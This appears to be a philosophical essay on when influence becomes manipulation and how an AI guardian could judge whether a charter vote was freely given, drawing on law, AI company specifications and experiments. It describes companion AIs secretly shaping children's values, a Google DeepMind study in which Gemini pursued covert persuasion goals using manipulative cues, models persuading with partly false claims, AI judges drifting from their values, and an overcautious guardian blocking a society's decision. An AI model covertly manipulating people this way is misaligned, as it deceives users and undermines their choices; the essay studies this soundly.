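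Bernays's phrase "the engineering of consent" covers much ordinary campaigning. In a narrower sense, engineering consent starts with shaping people's beliefs or preferences, and it need not involve deception. Suppose a company that builds communal housing wants the charter changed. For twenty years it runs free summer camps where children share rooms, meals and chores, and it tells their parents exactly why. The children enjoy the camps, and many grow up to value shared life above privacy. The company then campaigns for the change, declaring its financial interest and saying nothing false, and the former campers vote yes.

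They have no false beliefs, nobody has threatened them, and they know where their values came from. But the company that wanted their agreement also produced the preferences that led them to agree. The companion AIs in influence E did something similar in secret. A disclosure rule would remove the secrecy, but as the camps show, those seeking agreement could still produce the preferences behind it.

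We want people's consent partly because it can act as a check on whoever is asking for it. If the company could have obtained a yes to almost anything by running different camps, we learn about the company's plans from the yes, but rather little about whether the proposal is good for the voters. Bernard Williams stated a political version of this idea, the critical theory principle, under which people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the coercive power it is supposed to justify produced that acceptance. Planning also separates engineered consent from most adaptive preferences, which can develop without it.

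An unqualified version of the principle would condemn too much, including democracies that teach children to value democracy and later ask for their votes. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith complained in 1958 that advertising filled people with passions for silk shirts and orange squash. Friedrich Hayek replied that we learn nearly all our tastes from other people, including a taste for literature, which doesn't make those tastes worthless. How well this kind of engineering works is also in some doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the ethics of manipulation cites a 1997 study in which Michael Phillips used a large body of evidence to argue that critics vastly overestimate advertising's power. But a companion that has talked to a child every day for years has much more influence than an advertisement.

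A guardian could investigate some of the ways public schooling differs from the camps. Children usually have many teachers who disagree with one another, and no single party supplies most of their upbringing and then asks for a particular vote. These are differences of degree, so the guardian would again have to decide how much influence is too much.

### What people would have agreed to

If people's actual consent is doubtful, the guardian might ask what they would have accepted if they had understood. Similarly, under the North Carolina statute, the consent of a patient who had received no information was still valid if a reasonable person would have agreed after being told the facts. Doctors do something similar when they ask what an unconscious patient would have wanted, and they are right to, because somebody has to decide and the patient can't.

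Mira is a thirty-year-old voter whose companion AI warmed her to communal duty from the age of four. An idealised Mira who learns what the companion was doing but keeps her present values would probably vote yes. We can't say how a Mira who grew up without the companion would vote, because something else would have filled those hours, perhaps a devout grandmother or a different companion. The guardian might instead consult a reasonable person, but it would have to decide how much a reasonable person cares about independence. It could also imagine a Mira who knows everything and has vividly experienced both ways of life, but she might be so unlike the real one that it is hard to see why her preferences should settle the matter. Different ways of reaching that state may also give different answers, as Torges points out about simulated reflection.

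The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. It can help to show that an arrangement is fair, but it can't bind anybody who didn't agree. Similarly, hypothetical authorization isn't authorization in Faden and Beauchamp's sense, because an imaginary Mira hasn't taken responsibility for anything or given anyone the right to proceed.

Hypothetical consent is more useful as a reason to ask again. If the guardian suspects that voters would have refused had they known about the companions, it can tell them and hold another vote. If it relied on its predictions instead, the guardian would be revising the charter in the voters' place, even if its predictions were so good that it might consider another vote a waste of money.

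### Trust and the burden of proof

Courts have had to deal with this kind of problem even though philosophers disagree about autonomy. Under the doctrine of *undue influence*, English courts can set aside a gift or contract if one person obtained it by abusing another's trust. Because the important conversations usually happen in private and are hard to prove, courts can presume undue influence.

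The House of Lords explained how the presumption of undue influence works in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001). A person who wants to undo a transaction must show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The burden then shifts to the other party, and unless he produces evidence that she acted freely, the court may infer that he used undue influence. In some relationships, including those between solicitor and client and between doctor and patient, the law presumes the influence, so she need not prove it. The other party will often try to show that she had independent advice, although advice doesn't always rebut the presumption.

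*Allcard v Skinner* (1887) is especially close to the guardian's concerns. Miss Allcard joined a Protestant sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave large sums to its superior, Miss Skinner. The rules forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. Some years after leaving, she sued to recover what remained. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Lindley thought that she had experienced no unfair influence beyond what inevitably came from her training, her vows and the rules. The court nevertheless held that the presumption of undue influence applied and that Miss Skinner hadn't rebutted it. Miss Allcard lost only because she had waited too long to sue.

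The judges could look at the relationship, the size of the gifts and her access to advice without deciding whether her devotion was authentic. A charter could adopt a similar rule for anyone who holds voters' trust and also wants their votes. The makers of the companion AIs would have to show that users could hear independent views, and would lose if they had kept no evidence of this. This seems fairer than expecting the guardian to prove what happened in the voters' minds, since the makers control the records.

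The presumption still leaves room for judgment, because somebody has to decide which transactions call for explanation. Giving away most of one's property is clearly unusual, but there is no comparable standard for a normal change of basic values, and a guardian that found communal duty strange would demand an explanation more often. The doctrine also works unevenly in politics. A court can undo a gift, but if companions had warmed people to independence and the proposal had failed, there would be no new charter to set aside. A fair rule would have to let the guardian reopen a "no" as well.

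English law treats wills differently. It does not presume undue influence, so anyone who challenges a will on this ground has to prove coercion. In *Hall v Hall* (1868), the judge allowed appeals to affection, gratitude and pity, and said the person making a will may be led but not driven. If a vote is like a will, the moving film in influence A is plainly acceptable, and the companions probably are too. If it is more like a gift to a trusted adviser, the companions' makers have a lot to explain. A society would have to choose between these models before the guardian heard any evidence.

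### When some of the consents are bad

Noggle (2021) says in *Manipulation in Politics* that manipulation appears to undermine the consent on which democratic legitimacy depends. This can hardly mean that one manipulated voter voids an election. Every electorate includes some people who misunderstood the question or gave in to a relative, so by that standard no election would be valid.

Election law has two tests for when breaches of the rules void an election. In *Morgan v Simpson* (1975), officials rejected 44 ballot papers because they lacked an official mark. The losing candidate was 11 votes behind and would have won by 7 if those papers had counted, so the English Court of Appeal declared the election void. Lord Denning explained that a breach of the rules in an otherwise lawful election matters only if it affected the result. But if officials ran the election so badly that it wasn't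 substantially lawful, it was void even if the result was unaffected.

In a secret ballot, officials can't count the voters swayed by a false claim the way they can count unstamped ballot papers. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court faced this problem after voters narrowly rejected a 2016 initiative on the taxation of married couples, with 50.8 per cent against. The government had told them that about 80,000 two-earner couples paid more tax than they would if unmarried, but the true figure was about 454,000. The court annulled the vote in 2019. It didn't need to establish how many people the error had misled, because the error was serious and the margin was small enough that the result might have been different.

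A guardian could treat the false statistic in influence F in much the same way, especially when the 68 per cent yes vote only narrowly exceeds the two-thirds the charter requires. The companions are harder to assess. To decide whether they changed the result, the guardian would have to work out how a whole generation would have voted after a different upbringing, which is Mira's problem repeated for each member of that generation. The guardian could instead say that consent was defective on such a scale that the result doesn't matter, but it would then have to decide how widespread the defects must be.

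Faden and Beauchamp see no rational way to decide that medical consent rules are acceptable only if, say, 70 or 80 per cent of the resulting consents are genuine. They compare sets of rules instead. Other things being equal, one set is better if it produces more genuine consents, rejects fewer genuine ones and accepts fewer defective ones. This comparison is sensible but incomplete. A stricter rule for charter votes will usually accept fewer defective consents but reject more genuine ones, and the comparison gives no way to decide which error is worse.

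A collective decision can also go wrong when each person's consent is sound. Noggle points out that gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one side, changes the outcome without changing anyone's decision. Someone who arranges a series of votes can do the same. Suppose the charter society must choose whether to put independence first, put duty first, or rank the two equally, and its voters form three equal blocs. The first bloc prefers independence, then equal ranking, then duty. The second prefers equal ranking, then duty, then independence. The third prefers duty, then independence, then equal ranking, which it considers confused. Two-thirds of the voters therefore prefer independence to equal ranking, two-thirds prefer equal ranking to duty, and two-thirds prefer duty to independence.

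If the society votes first between duty and independence, duty wins and then loses to equality. If it votes first between independence and equality, independence wins and then loses to duty. If it votes first between equality and duty, equality wins and then loses to independence. Whoever sets the order can choose the charter, even if all the voters understand the questions, answer honestly and face no threats. A guardian that checked each voter's consent separately would not detect this control over the result.

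## How AI developers, regulators and researchers define manipulation

AI companies, lawmakers and researchers need working definitions of manipulation, even though philosophers haven't agreed on what it is. Hundreds of millions of people talk to the companies' systems, so the companies have to decide which kinds of influence those systems should avoid. Lawmakers have to say what they are prohibiting, and researchers need something they can count to measure how often a system manipulates people. All three groups have written definitions meant to be applied to real cases, but the dispute isn't settled. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the distinction between manipulation and legitimate persuasion contentious.

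### Anthropic's instructions to Claude

Anthropic trains its AI system, Claude, partly on *Claude's Constitution*, a long document about how the company wants Claude to behave. In it, Askell and Carlsmith define manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's beliefs or actions "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". They wrote the document mainly for Claude to read, so Claude has to interpret the definition that limits its own conduct.

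An attempt is enough to count as manipulation under this definition, so a lie that nobody believes could qualify. The definition mentions beliefs and actions but not values. The omission is probably accidental, and a change of values usually shows in what people do. Still, read literally, the definition might not cover the companion AIs in influence E, which made children warmer toward communal duty, until those children were old enough to vote.

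If "illegitimate" simply means wrong, this definition is moralized. Askell and Carlsmith make it easier to apply by listing some means they consider legitimate: sharing evidence, giving demonstrations or well-reasoned arguments, and appealing to emotions or self-interest in ways that are "accurate and relevant". They rule out bribing people to believe something and exploiting their psychological weaknesses or biases.

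These clauses draw on several philosophical accounts. "Bypass" recalls Lawrence Stern's definition, which, taken literally, excludes nagging and guilt trips. The condition on emotional appeals is close to the trickery account with objective ideals, and the ban on exploiting weaknesses to Joel Rudinow's view. Together the clauses cover more than any one would alone. But anyone who applied them to the moving film would still have to decide how relevant pity is when a society ranks duty against independence.

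A separate clause on deception covers false impressions created by selective emphasis or technically true statements. The AI tutor in influence B could violate this clause using only sound arguments. If a voter hears 12 true considerations out of 40 and takes them for a fair sample, the voter has a false impression of the other 28.

Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to protect people's ability to think for themselves, even where nobody would call its influence manipulative. They want it to be wary of promoting its own views because it talks with so many people that even a slight influence could affect a whole society. Human campaigners rarely have this problem, since a columnist who favours communal duty is only one voice among many. An AI system that gave every voter the same honest opinion could make a population's views more alike without wronging any particular voter.

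In Claude's constitution, Anthropic acknowledges that the line between manipulation and respectful influence "can get ethically complicated", and asks Claude to draw on its whole understanding of human ethics to find it. One warning sign, Anthropic suggests, is that Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling the person about the influence. This fits Anthropic's general preference for good judgment over strict rules, which it admits makes conduct somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate. That trade-off seems acceptable for an assistant, because a user who finds it too cautious can look for arguments elsewhere. An overcautious AI guardian of a society's values would block the whole society's decision, and the people who had voted for the change would want to know which rule they had broken.

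### OpenAI's rule against steering

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a similar document for the models behind ChatGPT. In one of its "red-line" principles, the company promises not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy, but it doesn't define manipulation there. A more specific rule forbids the assistant from steering a user in pursuit of its own agenda. Such steering can include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints, and refusing to discuss controversial topics.

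This rule depends mainly on the purpose behind an influence, so it is closest to the accounts by Gorin and Klenk, who look at how the influencer chose her method. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says taxes are bad and challenges the assistant to change the user's mind. The approved answer argues for taxes. If the user had asked for a balanced assessment, the same answer might well count as selective emphasis.

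People who ask for a one-sided argument know what is coming, which seems a good reason to treat it differently. But the request can also come from someone other than the user. OpenAI lets a business that builds on its models instruct the assistant to argue against affirmative action, and accepts that users may not know about the instruction. The company's usage policies prohibit some intentional deception, and outside customisation must not distort people's opinions where they expect objectivity, as they do in ChatGPT itself. The assistant is still following the business's agenda rather than its own, so if a campaign ran the AI tutor in influence B, the rule against steering might not apply, though the red-line principle could.

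On most moral questions, OpenAI wants the assistant to describe the significant views without taking a stance. The assistant should give the strongest arguments for each view and decide how much attention it gets by how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it. Fundamental violations of human rights are an exception, so the assistant should say plainly that slavery is wrong.

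That policy is reasonable for a tool people consult about current controversies, but it would be less neutral in a society that was revising its values. New moral views usually start with few supporters. If 5 per cent of citizens favour equal ranking when the charter debate opens, an assistant that gives their view 5 per cent of its attention will help keep it a minority view. In a society where nearly everybody accepted slavery, the same policy would have given abolitionist views very little attention, and whoever drafted the exceptions would probably not have included slavery.

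OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list further updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries cover topics such as teenage users and unsupported premises, but don't mention manipulation. Still, a company can rewrite its rules on influence at any time. A society that built its guardian on a commercial model would need to set its own fixed wording, or the company could change what "free and informed" means in practice without anyone voting on it.

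### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits manipulation by AI systems only when it is harmful or likely to be. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

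Courts are used to deciding what is "material", "appreciable" or "significant", so those words may be easier to apply than they seem. "Purposefully manipulative" is harder because it contains the word that needs defining. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, respects individual autonomy and may appeal to emotion as well as reason. This makes the law resemble the hidden-influence account, but what respecting autonomy involves still has to be specified. The condition about what a person would otherwise have decided raises the same difficulty as Mira's upbringing, because after years with a companion AI there may be no definite answer.

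The requirement of harm is similar to Anne Barnhill's condition that manipulation typically works against the target's interests. The requirement makes sense for consumer products because it keeps regulators from pursuing every trivial sales trick. In a vote on basic values, the guardian would have to decide whether coming to rank communal duty as high as independence significantly harms people, even though most of those who voted yes would say the change had done them good.

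### A definition for counting

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how often the company's Gemini 3 Pro tries to manipulate people and whether it changes their minds. They define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion, by contrast, has transparent goals, offers facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny.

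Under this definition, manipulation is harmful even when it fails, because the attempt disrespects the person's ability to deliberate. Akbulut and colleagues call this *process harm*. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the attempt changes a belief or action to the person's detriment. Unlike the AI Act, which relies largely on outcomes, Akbulut and colleagues also consider the process, partly because a company testing a model before release can observe what the model writes but not what will happen to its users.

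| Definition | Words that leave a judgment to the interpreter | Closest philosophical accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Askell and Carlsmith | "illegitimate", "bypass", "accurate and relevant" | Bypassing reason; trickery with objective ideals |
| OpenAI | "agenda", "relevant facts", "selective emphasis" | Negligence; failing to track reasons |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | "purposefully manipulative", "appreciably", "significant harm" | Hidden influence, with Barnhill's condition about interests |
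| Akbulut and colleagues | "circumventing", "capacity to reason", "misrepresenting" | Bypassing reason; trickery |

Nobody can tell from a chat log whether a model deliberately bypassed someone's reason, so Akbulut and colleagues count eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making someone doubt her surroundings, making her doubt her own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They chose these after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. A language model then marks the cues it finds in each message, regardless of what the tested model intended.

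The list is easier to apply than the definition, but it covers less. It doesn't include hiding one's purpose or presenting only the favourable facts, so the AI tutor in influence B could pass with no marks against it. A preacher who made her congregation feel guilty about a hungry neighbour might be marked down, even if the guilt was justified.

### What the experiment found

The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 participants: 3,590 in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. In each country, one study was about public policy, one about investment and one about health supplements. Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side, and the rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, which had a covert goal of winning them over to one side.

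Roughly half of the conversations used *explicit steering*, in which the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative cues. In the other half, they gave it the goal without that instruction and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate some of their bonus payment to a campaign group. The groups were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

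A participant who started out neutral or on the model's side counted as having changed her mind if her belief grew stronger. One who started out opposed had to cross the midpoint, so a move from 49 to 51 counted, but a much larger move from 10 to 49 did not.

In the policy studies, 30.3 per cent of the model's messages contained at least one cue under explicit steering, compared with 8.8 per cent when the model was given only a goal. Both versions of the model outperformed the cards on three of the four measures. Although the explicitly steered version used cues more than three times as often, neither version did significantly better than the other.

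Results were more mixed on the other subjects. In the investment studies, both versions again beat the cards on three measures, and explicit steering was better than the other version at strengthening beliefs people already held. In the health studies, explicit steering flipped more opinions than the other version or the cards, but the version without that instruction strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a guardian couldn't safely assume that a system tested on one population would affect another in the same way.

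In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt seemed to backfire. They were correlated with less change in the model's favour, while maligning other groups and sowing doubt about a person's surroundings were correlated with more change in belief. These correlations don't establish cause, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. The model may have used guilt when a person was already resisting, in which case guilt wouldn't explain why they stayed unconvinced.

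Akbulut and colleagues conclude that one has to measure attempts at manipulation separately from their effects, and their results support this. A guardian could not infer from many manipulative cues in a campaign that they had swung the vote, or from a large swing that anybody had used such cues. The researchers call their measure of effects *persuasive* efficacy, because people may have changed their minds for good reasons.

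Even the meaning of the 8.8 per cent depends on the definition chosen. In both versions, the model concealed its goal from the person it was talking to, so nearly every conversation was manipulative under the hidden-influence account, including those without any cues. The experiment also provides little evidence about influence E, since each person had only one short text exchange, and the researchers name companionship as a setting that needs separate study.

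### When raters disagree

Before using a language model to mark the cues, the researchers tested whether it marked them as people would. They collected 5,401 annotations from crowd-workers, and more from experts and their own team, on 499 messages from 271 conversations. They tested the model only on policy conversations, so they report cue frequencies only for those.

Agreement between raters is easy to overstate when most messages contain nothing suspicious. Imagine two raters who each flag 8.8 per cent of messages completely at random. They will agree about 84 per cent of the time, mostly because both leave the same message unflagged. If they each flag 30.3 per cent at random, they will agree about 58 per cent of the time. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called *kappa*:

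κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Two raters who agree on 90 per cent of messages have a kappa of about 0.76 if each flags 30.3 per cent of them, but only about 0.38 if each flags 8.8 per cent. If a guardian announced 90 per cent agreement among its judges, the public might therefore learn little about how far that agreement exceeded chance.

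Raters can disagree about whether a message is manipulative even if there is a fact of the matter. Radiologists disagree about some X-rays even though the patient either has a fracture or doesn't. Raters may be tired, have vague instructions, or lack context, such as whether a promise in the message was true. More context and clearer instructions should reduce this disagreement. If raters still disagreed afterwards, with supporters of communal duty repeatedly clearing the film and opponents of communal duty repeatedly flagging it, their values would be a more likely explanation than carelessness.

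High agreement among raters doesn't prove that they are accurate either. Raters who share a culture may share its blind spots, and training almost any group on the same definition can make its members agree. AI judges make this worse, because a thousand copies of one model might agree about nearly every message just because they are copies. The guardian would learn more from a few judges who reached their views independently.

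### Persuasion that works by supplying claims

Most of the eight cues are crude, and recent evidence suggests that AI systems can persuade people without them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments on political issues with about 77,000 people. Akbulut and colleagues summarise the results as showing that factually rich answers did more to persuade people than personalisation or model size. Lin and colleagues (2025) also found that AI systems persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. The evidence on personalisation is mixed, since Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

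A system that changes people's minds by giving them information does what most definitions of rational persuasion require. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. The models persuaded people with a large number of apparent facts, some of which were false.

A listener can weigh two or three claims on their merits, but she can't check all 25 that a system produces in ten minutes, and she may reasonably take the number as a sign that the case is strong. This inference doesn't bypass her reason. It would be fairly reliable with a human speaker, who has to know a good deal to come up with 25 relevant facts, but it is much less reliable with a system that can produce as many for either side.

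A rule against false claims wouldn't sort these cases well. If each claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, a conversation with 25 claims has only about a 28 per cent chance of containing no errors. A guardian that allowed no false claims would reject nearly three-quarters of such conversations, along with many honest human ones. If it objected only to deliberate falsehoods, it might excuse them all, since a model may produce false claims that nobody planned. It could instead ask whether the false claims were what changed people's minds. Researchers could test this by giving some people the same conversation with the errors removed. If those people changed their minds just as often, the guardian would still have to decide whether 24 true claims from one side had informed them or overwhelmed them.

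Information may also explain part of the effect that Akbulut and colleagues measured. The model's effect was greatest in the investment studies, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking with it may have helped people engage more deeply with the technical details than reading cards did. If so, some participants moved their money because a system with a covert goal had helped them understand the choice.

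## Tests that try to avoid choosing a theory

The people who moved their money in the Google DeepMind experiment didn't know that the model was arguing for one side. If they had known and moved it anyway, there would be less reason to worry about them. A guardian could check this without first deciding whether Frankfurt, Christman or Oshana was right about autonomy. Several other tests are attractive because they also replace a disputed theory with something the guardian can observe, or at least simulate.

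### Explaining the influence

To apply a disclosure test, the guardian writes an honest account of what the influencer did, why she did it and how it works, then checks whether the influence still works on people who have read the account. Suppose the film in influence A raises support for the charter proposal from 40 to 60 per cent of voters, but only to 52 per cent among those who first read how the film-maker chose the scenes and the music. Then 12 of the 20 percentage points the film added remain after disclosure. The false statistic in influence F would lose much more of its effect, because the guardian would have to disclose that it is false.

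In *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, Dowding and Oprea (2024) propose a hypothetical version for influences that give people no explicit reasons, as many nudges do. We imagine what the influencer would say if she intended to be truthful and relevant. A cafeteria manager could say that he put the salad at eye level because people tend to choose what they see there and he wants them to eat well. A supermarket might have to say that it sold the eye-level shelf to the highest bidder. The more embarrassing the statement would be for the influencer to make, the more manipulative the influence is. We can also ask whether the people she influenced would feel manipulated if they heard it.

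Embarrassment is a poor test of manipulation by zealots, who may be proud of what they do. Relying on the reactions of the people influenced has a different problem. Dowding and Oprea surmise that people will feel manipulated only if they disagree with the reasons behind an influence. If that is right, most supporters of communal duty will say the film isn't manipulative and most opponents will say it is, so the guardian will learn little from their reactions beyond how they intend to vote.

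Some influences also work after disclosure. Dowding and Oprea mention a Twitter user who knows that an algorithm picks posts to provoke her emotions but still feels their pull. Nagging works even when it is disclosed, and so did the housing company's summer camps. By contrast, a teacher may pretend not to know an answer so that her pupil will work it out. Telling him beforehand would ruin the lesson, but he has little reason to object to the pretense.

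The test assumes that people respond to the explanation as they should. Someone who learns that she is religious because her parents were may lose her faith, although where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true. The film may have lost eight points because voters realised that the music had swayed them too much, or because they disliked hearing that somebody was trying to influence them. The guardian's wording matters too. If it wrote that the music "intensifies pity", the film would probably lose a different number of points than if it wrote that the music "helps viewers grasp what hunger is like".

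### Asking people afterwards

*Hindsight endorsement* is a person's approval of how her values changed, given after the change. The guardian can test for it simply by waiting and then asking. A drinker whose family pressured him into a clinic may resent it at the time and be grateful a year later, and his gratitude is a good reason to think better of what they did. Regret can be just as informative, because people who have left a controlling group often recognise pressure they couldn't see from inside it.

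The guardian has to ask about the method as well as the result. A woman whose brother tricked her into moving to another city may love the city and still resent the trick. The voters in influence E endorse their warmth towards communal duty, but nobody has yet asked them what they think of companions that secretly cultivated it.

Their answer would be weak evidence if the companions had also taught them to approve of companions, just as Beth's brainwashers made her endorse the new values they gave her. Suppose half the electorate had an ordinary upbringing, and 80 per cent of them approve of how they came by their values. The other half grew up with the companions, and 95 per cent of them approve. About 54 per cent of the voters who approve would then have had companions, so approval is very slight evidence that something went wrong. But 80 per cent of those who disapprove would have had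 an ordinary upbringing, so a guardian that treated complaints as a sign of manipulation would mostly investigate ordinary upbringings.

One possible test is to discount any approval that the influence itself produced. To apply it, the guardian would have to know which of a voter's standards the companions had not influenced, which would require something like the historical theories of autonomy that the test was supposed to replace. Waiting for the influence to wear off would not help either if it has lasted since childhood.

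Even for brief influences, somebody has to choose when to ask the person about them. Tomas, who went to the revival out of curiosity, might the next morning be glad he went, a year later be embarrassed, and after ten years be glad again. The test also depends on a later self being a competent judge of what happened to an earlier one. That is reasonable for the drinker, whose judgment the clinic plausibly improved. To say the same of Tomas, the guardian would have to think the revival hadn't made Tomas's judgment worse.

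### Comparing true claims with false ones

A good method of persuasion should be harder to use for falsehoods than for truths. The guardian can test a method by having people or AI systems use it to argue for true and false claims that the guardian has already checked, then measuring how far belief in each kind rises. A method that raised the share of listeners who believe a true claim by 20 percentage points, and the share who believe a false claim by only 4, would do better on this test than a method that raised both by 30.

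The second method produces more true beliefs, and a campaigner who was sure of her facts might prefer it. But if half of the claims are true, five out of six people persuaded by the first method now believe something true, compared with half of those persuaded by the second, so the fact that the second method changed someone's mind is no evidence that she is now right.

This test suits AI systems that persuade people with many apparent facts. A guardian could have such a system argue for 100 true claims and 100 false ones without first deciding whether 25 claims in ten minutes overwhelm anyone's reason. The guardian would still have to decide how sensitive to truth a method must be, because even the better method spreads some falsehoods, and a gain of 4 points in an electorate of 900,000 is 36,000 people.

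The test could also help with the philosopher Thomas Christiano's account of manipulation in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*. On his account, a person wrongfully manipulates someone if she influences him through a flawed process of reasoning, knowing that it works because he is unaware of the flaw or can't correct it. Their purposes must also conflict, so that without the flaw he would have gone in a direction she doesn't want. The flaw might be a false premise, a fear that interferes with his thinking or a hasty inference such as guilt by association. Christiano offers this as a sufficient condition and argues that several broader definitions fail. For example, some philosophers define manipulation as indifference to whether people are moved by good reasons, but he points out that a manipulator can feel regret and wish that reasons had worked. A guardian using his account needs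 to know which processes are flawed, and one way to find out is to measure them, which would presumably show that guilt by association works about as well against the innocent as against the guilty.

Trust is harder to assess this way. Patients who trust their doctor believe the true things she tells them, and they would believe false things from her almost as readily. Deferring to an honest doctor would therefore fail the test, although it is one of the more sensible ways to form beliefs about one's health. Her training and honesty protect the patients, but the guardian doesn't measure these when it compares methods of persuasion.

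For values, the guardian would need a substitute for truth. It might test methods on factual claims and assume that the ones that do well can also be trusted with values. But a moving film could teach statistics badly and still be an excellent way to appreciate what suffering is like. If Hume was right, the film's effect on people's basic concerns may be neither correct nor incorrect.

A more promising idea is to use moral questions that nearly everyone now considers settled. The guardian could check whether a method is better at persuading people that slavery is wrong than at persuading them that it is acceptable. But a method that told people what most of their fellow citizens think would do extremely well on this test, and it would have done equally well in a slave-owning society with the answers reversed. So the test assumes both that values can be right or wrong and that the guardian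 already has a reliable sample of the right ones. If a proposal would overturn something most people believe, that sample is least reliable on the question at issue.

### Contradiction and the less-informed judge

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden et al.) lists three reasons to suspect that an AI system's values have drifted after it has learned something new. The reasons were meant for an AI judge interpreting an institution's fixed goal. A guardian could apply all three to its own judges, and might be tempted to apply them to the voters.

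One sign of drift is that any sensible listener who heard the original system state its values would see that the later system's desires contradict them. Suppose the founders of the charter society said that nobody may lose the vote because of an opinion. An AI judge then spends a year studying the politics of communal duty and approves a bill to disenfranchise its opponents. Comparing the bill with the founders' words should be enough to make people suspect drift.

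If the guardian applied the same comparison to the electorate, it would condemn the proposal to rank duty and independence equally, because the charter ranks independence first. It would also condemn every other real revision. Contradicting the original values is a sign of failure in a judge whose job is to apply them, but it is the purpose of a vote to revise them. The guardian could avoid this result by treating only some values as fixed, but then someone would have to say which ones, and why the founders' words should take priority over what people have learned since.

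The next sign comes from an earlier version of the same system. The institution gives it a limited but faithful summary of what the more-informed version wants or how it reasoned. If the summary makes the earlier version confident that the later one has broken a rule the earlier one never wanted broken, the institution should suspect drift. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests having less-informed versions supervise and question the more-informed ones, and perhaps having limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make an earlier version object. This could catch a judge that had reasoned its way to something monstrous by many small steps, each of which looked sensible from the one before.

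It could also wrongly flag many good decisions. As Finnveden and his co-authors say in a footnote, it is usually easy to make a good decision sound terrible if the summary leaves out anything crucial. For example, a summary could truthfully say that a woman put a man to sleep, cut him open and took out part of his body, without mentioning that she was a surgeon and he had appendicitis. Searching through many summaries makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose each accurate summary of a good decision has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the earlier judge object, independently of the others. A system that tries 10,000 summaries will almost certainly find one that does. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5 per cent across all 10,000, the chance for each summary would have to be below about one in 195,000.

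The footnote proposes either defining "faithful" strictly or setting a very high bar that the earlier version must meet before deciding that the later one is wrong. Both would help, but a strict definition has to specify which facts are crucial. A summary of the charter proposal could mention that neighbours would gain a claim on people's time or that fewer old people would die alone. Voters disagree about which of these facts a fair summary must include.

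A less-informed judge may also object even when the summary is complete and fair. A pious villager of 1600, told that his descendants would let people deny God in public, might well be confident that they had broken a rule he never wanted broken. We generally think they had learned something. Giving the earlier version a veto assumes that the rules it would never want broken should be kept, and that nothing learned later would justify breaking them.

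### The order of the arguments

The remaining sign in *AGI and Lock-in* is that a more-informed system's judgment depends on the order in which it hears the arguments, or on some other feature of the process that should be irrelevant. An institution tests for this by giving restarted copies of an AI judge the same evidence in different orders. The test would be a good way to catch a judge that simply agreed with whoever spoke last. Nobody can run it on a human judge, who remembers the first hearing.

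Suppose a guardian runs its judge 600 times on whether the campaign for the charter proposal was free and informed, giving it three arguments each time. Argument 1 comes first in 200 runs, and 90 per cent of those end in approval. It comes later in the other 400, and 40 per cent of those end in approval.

| When the judge hears argument 1 | Runs | Approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 180 | 90% |
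| Later | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| All runs | 600 | 340 | 56.7% |

The judge strongly favoured approval when it heard argument 1 first and leaned against approval otherwise. With this many runs, a difference of 50 points is far too large to be chance. If the guardian reports only the total, the public will see a modest majority of 56.7 per cent for approval, as if the judge had found the case fairly close, although neither group's result was near that figure.

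The majority also depends on how many runs are in each group. If *f* is the share of runs in which argument 1 comes first, the overall approval rate is

0.9 × *f* + 0.4 × (1 − *f*) = 0.4 + 0.5 × *f*

which is above one half only when *f* is more than 0.2. Shuffling three arguments at random puts argument 1 first in a third of the runs, as here, so the campaign passes. But shuffling six arguments would put it first in only a sixth of them. If the judge otherwise behaved the same way, the approval rate would fall to 48.3 per cent and the campaign would fail. An opponent could therefore change the result by dividing the other two arguments into five.

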